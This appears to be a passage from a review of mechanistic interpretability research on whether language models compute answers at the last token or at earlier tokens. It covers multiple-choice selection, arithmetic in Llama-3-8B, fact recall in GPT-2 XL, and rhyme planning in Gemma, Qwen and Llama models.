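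Eliasof also replaced one option with another text of the same length, then copied only that option's states into the original run. Near the minimum, this made the replacement the model's preferred answer in about one case in ten. What the model stores at an option can therefore affect its later preference. But the copied states contain the option's meaning as well as any judgement about it, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had already chosen. The study supports the view that the model chooses in the late layers, but it could do so at a token before the last one.

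### Choosing a panel in an image

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) identified the token and layer at which Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, makes a choice. The model received a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and a question such as "What is the letter inside the star?" As in a multiple-choice question, it had to choose a panel and then give its letter.

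The researchers patched the last token, a colon, from a run with a different image and question:

- Up to layer 20 of 36, the answer almost never changed.
- At layers 23 to 29, the model gave the letter in its own image at the other run's panel, so the patch carried a location.
- From layer 30 on, the model gave the other run's letter.

The location came from an earlier token, the word for the shape, where sixteen heads in layers 15 to 21 match the word against the image. Replacing their outputs moved the answer to the other run's panel in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads. Another sixteen heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, carry the location to the colon. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked these heads from attending to the text, the model kept its original answer in only 7.8% of cases.

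The result differed when several panels matched and the model had to list their letters. After each letter it wrote a comma, and it chose the next panel at that comma, which was then the last token. To find the layer where it chose, the researchers hid the next matching panel from all text tokens, starting at a given layer. If the model had not yet chosen by that layer, it should skip to the following match.

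| Panel hidden from | Model skips to the following match (%) |
|---|---|
| First layer | 84.8 |
| Layer 20 | 72.2 |
| Layer 21 | 37.4 |
| Layer 25 | 2.8 |

The choice therefore happens mostly in layers 20 to 25, and it depends on a record of how far along the strip the list has reached. In one test, the researchers took a run in which the model had already given the letters from panels 2 and 4. They copied the comma's state into the colon of another run, whose matching panels were 1, 2, 3 and 6. The model would choose panel 3 if the copied state held a count of two answers, or panel 1 if it held a record of the individual panels. At layer 20, it chose panel 6, the first match after panel 4, in 98.4% of cases.

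The comma token also seems to find the matching panels largely by itself, since patching a different set of matches into the word for the shape changed the next answer in only 21% of cases. The last token can therefore select the next panel, even in a model that makes a single choice earlier. No small group of heads was responsible for this selection.

### Do the two views conflict?

The last-token studies mostly describe how the model names the letter of its answer, while the earlier-token studies mostly describe how it chooses the answer. The correct-letter heads in Chinchilla and the late layers in Olmo turn a position into a letter, and the model would need them wherever the position came from. Wong and colleagues' probes find the position before the answer tokens. Their patching also shows that the marks on individual options affect the result.

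It is less clear which token compares the marks, which the model must do when several options look partly right. The winner can be read at the line break after the list, but patching it there had almost no effect. Chinchilla's content gatherers could make the comparison at the last token, since softmax would give the most attention to the most strongly marked option. They sometimes split their attention between options, as we would expect if the model had not yet chosen a winner. In that case, the last token would still choose the answer, but it would rely on earlier tokens' evaluations of the options.

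One could test this by moving the marks while keeping the content gatherers' attention at its original values. If the answer still changed, the comparison would have to happen elsewhere. Another test could put the options before the question, which would rule out marks on the options. Lieberum, Wiegreffe, Wong and their colleagues all put the question first.

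## How much can the last token compute by itself?

In Llama-3-8B, nearly all the computation for a simple sum can happen at the last token. The other tokens mainly supply their numbers, which the last token can receive in two middle layers. Results for facts and rhymes vary more, because models can do part of the computation at earlier tokens. Many of these experiments force a model to compute its answer in one particular way, so they show what the last token can compute, which may differ from what it computes in an ordinary run.

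### A sum with the other tokens held back

*All for One* asks how little computation a model needs at the other tokens to complete a sum such as "42 + 20 + 15 =" in one step. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, which the study numbers from 0. The researchers restricted them in three stages:

1. In layers 0 to 14, no token gets any information about another token's number.
2. In layers 15 and 16, the last token can attend to every position. The others can attend only to themselves and the first position.
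3. In layers 17 to 31, the last token can also attend only to itself and the first position.

The first stage uses context-aware mean ablation. This replaces each token's state after the first 15 layers with an average over prompts of the same form that have the same token $x_t$ in that place:

$$\tilde h_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\,h_t(\mathbf{x}') \;\big|\; x'_t = x_t\,\big]$$

For the token *20*, the researchers run the model on openings with a random first number, such as "7 + 20" and "88 + 20", and average the states at *20*. Later tokens can't affect these states because of the causal mask. The average still encodes that the second number in a sum is 20, but it no longer depends on the original first number, 42. For the last token, they average over different values of all three numbers, so the result reflects the form of the task but not the specific numbers.

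The other two stages use attention-based peeking, which blocks attention to the forbidden positions the way the causal mask does. The first position stays available because it is the attention sink, and blocking it ruined the model's performance.

After layer 16, the last token gets no more information about the numbers and has 15 layers left to produce 77. The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right. Accuracy collapsed when the first stage lasted one layer longer, and the model needed both transfer layers.

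A model could in principle add 42 and 20 at the token *20* and pass on 62. The restricted model can't, because the state at *20* never depends on the 42, so it must do all the adding at the last token.

The researchers also tried four cruder ways of isolating the tokens, such as copying their initial vectors straight to layer 15 or letting each token attend only to itself and the first position. All four reduced accuracy to zero. The early layers evidently do some necessary processing at the other tokens, but this processing can be the same for every sum of that form, so averaging preserves it.

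### Where the restricted model fails

The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy and the share of its correct answers that the restricted model also got right, both as percentages. The researchers used the same three stages throughout.

| Prompt | Full model's accuracy | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| A − B − C | 74.8 | 99.5 |
| A − B + C | 29.6 | 31.2 |
| A + B | 96.2 | 85.4 |
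| A × B | 93.7 | 71.0 |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100 | 100 |
| Story about cookies, addition | 99.8 | 0.5 |
| Python program, addition | 99.9 | 0.1 |

The low score on A − B + C is probably due more to the model than to the restriction, since the full model was usually wrong too. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B solved 97.7% of these sums, and its restricted version kept 96.7% of them.

The last two rows are real failures. The story reads "John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have", so the arithmetic is the same as in A + B. The researchers conclude that such prompts need further components for understanding language or code. The other tokens may have to exchange information about the numbers, or the last token may need more than two layers to collect it. The researchers didn't report results with a longer transfer stage for these prompts, so the result doesn't show that the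 last token can't solve them.

Two older models did worse even on simple arithmetic with two numbers. Pythia-6.9B kept 49–78% of its correct answers with seven transfer layers, depending on the operation, and GPT-J kept 44–79% with eight. All of these models represent each number in the test as a single token. Qwen and Gemma split numbers into digits, so testing them would require changes to the method.

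### Does the unrestricted model add this way?

Even if a model can add at the last token when forced to, it might normally add elsewhere. To check this, *All for One* also made smaller changes to the full Llama-3-8B, blocking the last token's attention to the rest of the sum in one layer at a time. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop in performance on every task, and blocking layer 16 reduced performance on all but two.

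The researchers then removed heads from these two layers in the full model. With 59 of the 64 heads removed, the model still solved 98.8% of the A + B + C sums, but removing three more reduced its accuracy to 6.6%. Three of the important heads attend from the last token to the first, second and third numbers respectively. Unlike filter heads, which attend to whichever item fits a condition, each of these attends to a fixed position in the sum. The full model therefore collects the numbers much as the restricted one does.

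The two models differ, though. Blocking layer 13 also hurt the full model on A − B − C. In the restricted model, layer 13 can't move any numbers to the last token, yet that model kept 99.5% of the right answers. The full model seems to use a step it doesn't need.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, studied the same model on prompts such as "Calculate: 347+218 =". Yan patched states between pairs of prompts, replacing either the last token's state or the states of all the other tokens. In the numbering used above, the result changed abruptly at layer 16:

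| State replaced after | Last token patched | All other tokens patched |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 15 or earlier | Never gives the other prompt's sum | Gives it about 99% of the time |
| Layer 16 or later | Always gives it | Almost never gives it |

The architecture guarantees the two ends of this pattern but doesn't determine where the change happens or how abrupt it is. When Yan also removed all attention from layer 17 onwards, the model kept at least 99.9% of its right answers. Removing it from layer 16 onwards left almost none. So if attention is intact through layer 16, the last token can finish the sum without any more information from other tokens.

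The studies disagree slightly about layer 15. In Yan's patching experiments, what the last token had gathered by the end of that layer made almost no difference to the answer, but in *All for One*, blocking the last token's attention at that layer did serious damage. The studies used different prompts and number ranges, which may explain the disagreement.

Yan's patches also can't show whether the other tokens supply numbers or partial sums, because replacing all of them would change the answer either way. A more specific patch could test this by replacing the state at *20* in the run on "42 + 20 + 15" with its state from "60 + 20 + 15". The answer should move from 77 towards 95 if the model normally stores a running total there, and stay at 77 if *20* supplies only its own value. Context-aware mean ablation makes a similar change but inserts an average, which may affect later layers less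 than a specific wrong total would.

Other studies of arithmetic found similar results for the later layers. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), an earlier causal study found that attention carries the relevant input to the final token, where MLPs produce the result. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) tested Llama 3.2-3B on longer calculations. An intermediate result became the top-scoring word in layers 16 to 27 on 64% of prompts, each time just after an MLP. Removing all attention in layer 0 made 96% of the answers wrong. This doesn't contradict *All for One*, because the averages used there preserve the general context that removing attention destroys.

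A capable model may also do part of the computation before the last token if the prompt provides extra positions for it. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) placed filler tokens, which add no information, between a question and the point where DeepSeek V3 had to answer. Without filler, the answer position's attention to the question peaked at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, it fell to 3–4% in that layer, while the filler received 13% when there were ten tokens and 18% when there were a hundred. The filler tokens attended to the question and to one another. Intermediate values could be read from the filler positions, and transplanting the stored keys and values from those positions showed that the answer depended on them.

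### Two places where GPT-2 recalls facts

In a sum, the prompt supplies everything except the result. For a fact such as the location of the Space Needle, the model must also retrieve something it learned in training. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where this happens with a method they called causal tracing:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all its states.
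2. Run it again with random noise added to the initial vectors of "The Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved state, and measure how much of Seattle's probability comes back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state had the strongest effects at the last token of the prompt in the late layers, which Meng and colleagues called unsurprising, and at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. Restoring that subject token's state after layer 15 brought back 8.7 points.

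At the subject, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs recall facts about the Space Needle at the tokens of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the last token. On this view, little of the recall happens at the last token.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found the same two places in GPT-J. But *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the analysis and found that many individual facts didn't show the pattern. Even when the results were averaged across facts, MLPs had a weak but visible effect at the last token.

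### Swapping weights instead of states

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) argues that patching can't show where a model recalls a fact. This is because the last token's state at a late layer already includes whatever the subject's tokens supplied, and patching it at an early layer may overwrite information that determines what the last token reads in later layers.

Their alternative changes the weights and lets the model compute its own states. They fine-tuned small models on invented facts, for example that Tom Cruise and Josh Hartnett starred together in a film called *Difficult Pair*. They then ran a prompt such as "Tom Cruise starred in a movie with", using the fine-tuned weights at some token positions and the original weights at the rest.

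When only the last token uses the fine-tuned weights, the original weights still produce the state at "Tom Cruise", so that state can't contain the new co-star. If "Josh" becomes likely anyway, the computation at the last token must have retrieved the fact. If "Josh" becomes likely when only the actor's name uses the fine-tuned weights, the new information must have entered at the name, and the original weights at the last token were enough to extract it.

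| Positions with fine-tuned weights | Recall of the new facts |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | Nearly as good as the fully fine-tuned model |
| First actor's name only | Partial in some models and sentences |
| Last token only | Partial, and much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| Everything except these two places | Near zero |

Nief and colleagues call the two routes enrichment and recall. Either could be enough in some cases, and the model needed at least one. The researchers counted an answer as right if the correct name was among the five most likely tokens. The pattern was similar when the prompt ended in "An actor named", so recall doesn't depend on the prompt ending in a word like "with".

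A model trained only on "A starred with B" usually fails to learn "B starred with A". Researchers used this to test which weights recall a fact. They trained one model on the form of the task without the fact in the tested direction, and another on both directions. They then moved parts of the second model into the first at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, moving the MLPs and the attention output matrices ($W_O$) in the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the performance. The weights that determine where attention goes mattered little, provided they had been trained on the form of the task. This is strong evidence that the last token can retrieve a fact instead of merely copying it from the subject.

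Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate recall at the subject in GPT-2 XL, which seemed to have the strongest enrichment route of the four models. When every position except the last used the fine-tuned weights, GPT-2 XL did much better than the others, whose accuracy was near zero. The last token therefore seems more important for recall in the newer models. But the original weights at the last position had not been trained on the form of the task either, so the near-zero scores may not be entirely due to the missing fact.

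Grafting tests whether a route is sufficient, but a fully fine-tuned model may use both routes at once. The models were also small (1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters), and the facts were new and mostly learned from templates. When Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about recent films, each route was weaker alone, but the two together still recovered nearly everything. Models could rely on the two routes in different proportions for facts learned in the original training, and the memory heads that act at the last token when prompt and memory conflict might draw on either route.

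### Choosing a rhyme at the line break

When a model has processed the first line of a couplet, the last token is the line break. The model could select a rhyme there and store it for later, or select one only at the end of the second line. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested which of these happens in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word that would end the second line. In the largest models, probes at the line break did much better than probes at the words that followed, and this advantage grew with model size. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. So the line break contained information about the coming rhyme, but that information could have come just from attending to the word that the second line had to rhyme with.

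Ma and Rui tested whether the models used the information by patching states between first lines with different endings, such as "dark" and "night". The table shows the percentage of second lines that rhymed with the other ending when they patched one position at every layer.

| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
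| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. In that model, patching the rhyme word at a single layer worked in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30, where patching the line break began to work. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 moved the information from the rhyme word to the line break. Patching only what these heads moved changed the rhyme in 57% of cases, compared with 63% for patching the whole state at the best layer. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but a larger steering test gave the same result.

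Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test, is another such model. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models by adding the average difference between lines with two different rhymes. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all of them. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma 2 9B.

The vectors also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. One line from Gemma 2 9B originally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards *-ight*, it became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues count this as planning. At the last word, though, steering mostly worked in the lower layers, where it may simply have had the same effect as replacing that word in the input.

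In Gemma 2 9B, they also found two heads that read the rhyme from the end of the first line. These heads attended there from every word of the second line but made a large difference only at certain points, usually near the end of that line. Replacing their outputs at the current last token reproduced 59–93% of the steering effect in four examples. So even when an earlier token stores the rhyme, the model needs further computation at the current last token to turn it into a word.

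The last token can also work out a word that comes after the next one. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen3 models openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to anticipate "accountant" to continue with "an". They found features for the coming noun at the final "is", and switching them off made the model worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five made it choose "an" more often where it had been wrong. Among the models whose features they examined, only the one with 14 billion parameters chose "an" reliably. The 4 and 8 billion parameter models had similar features, but fewer of them were active when the models wrongly chose "a".
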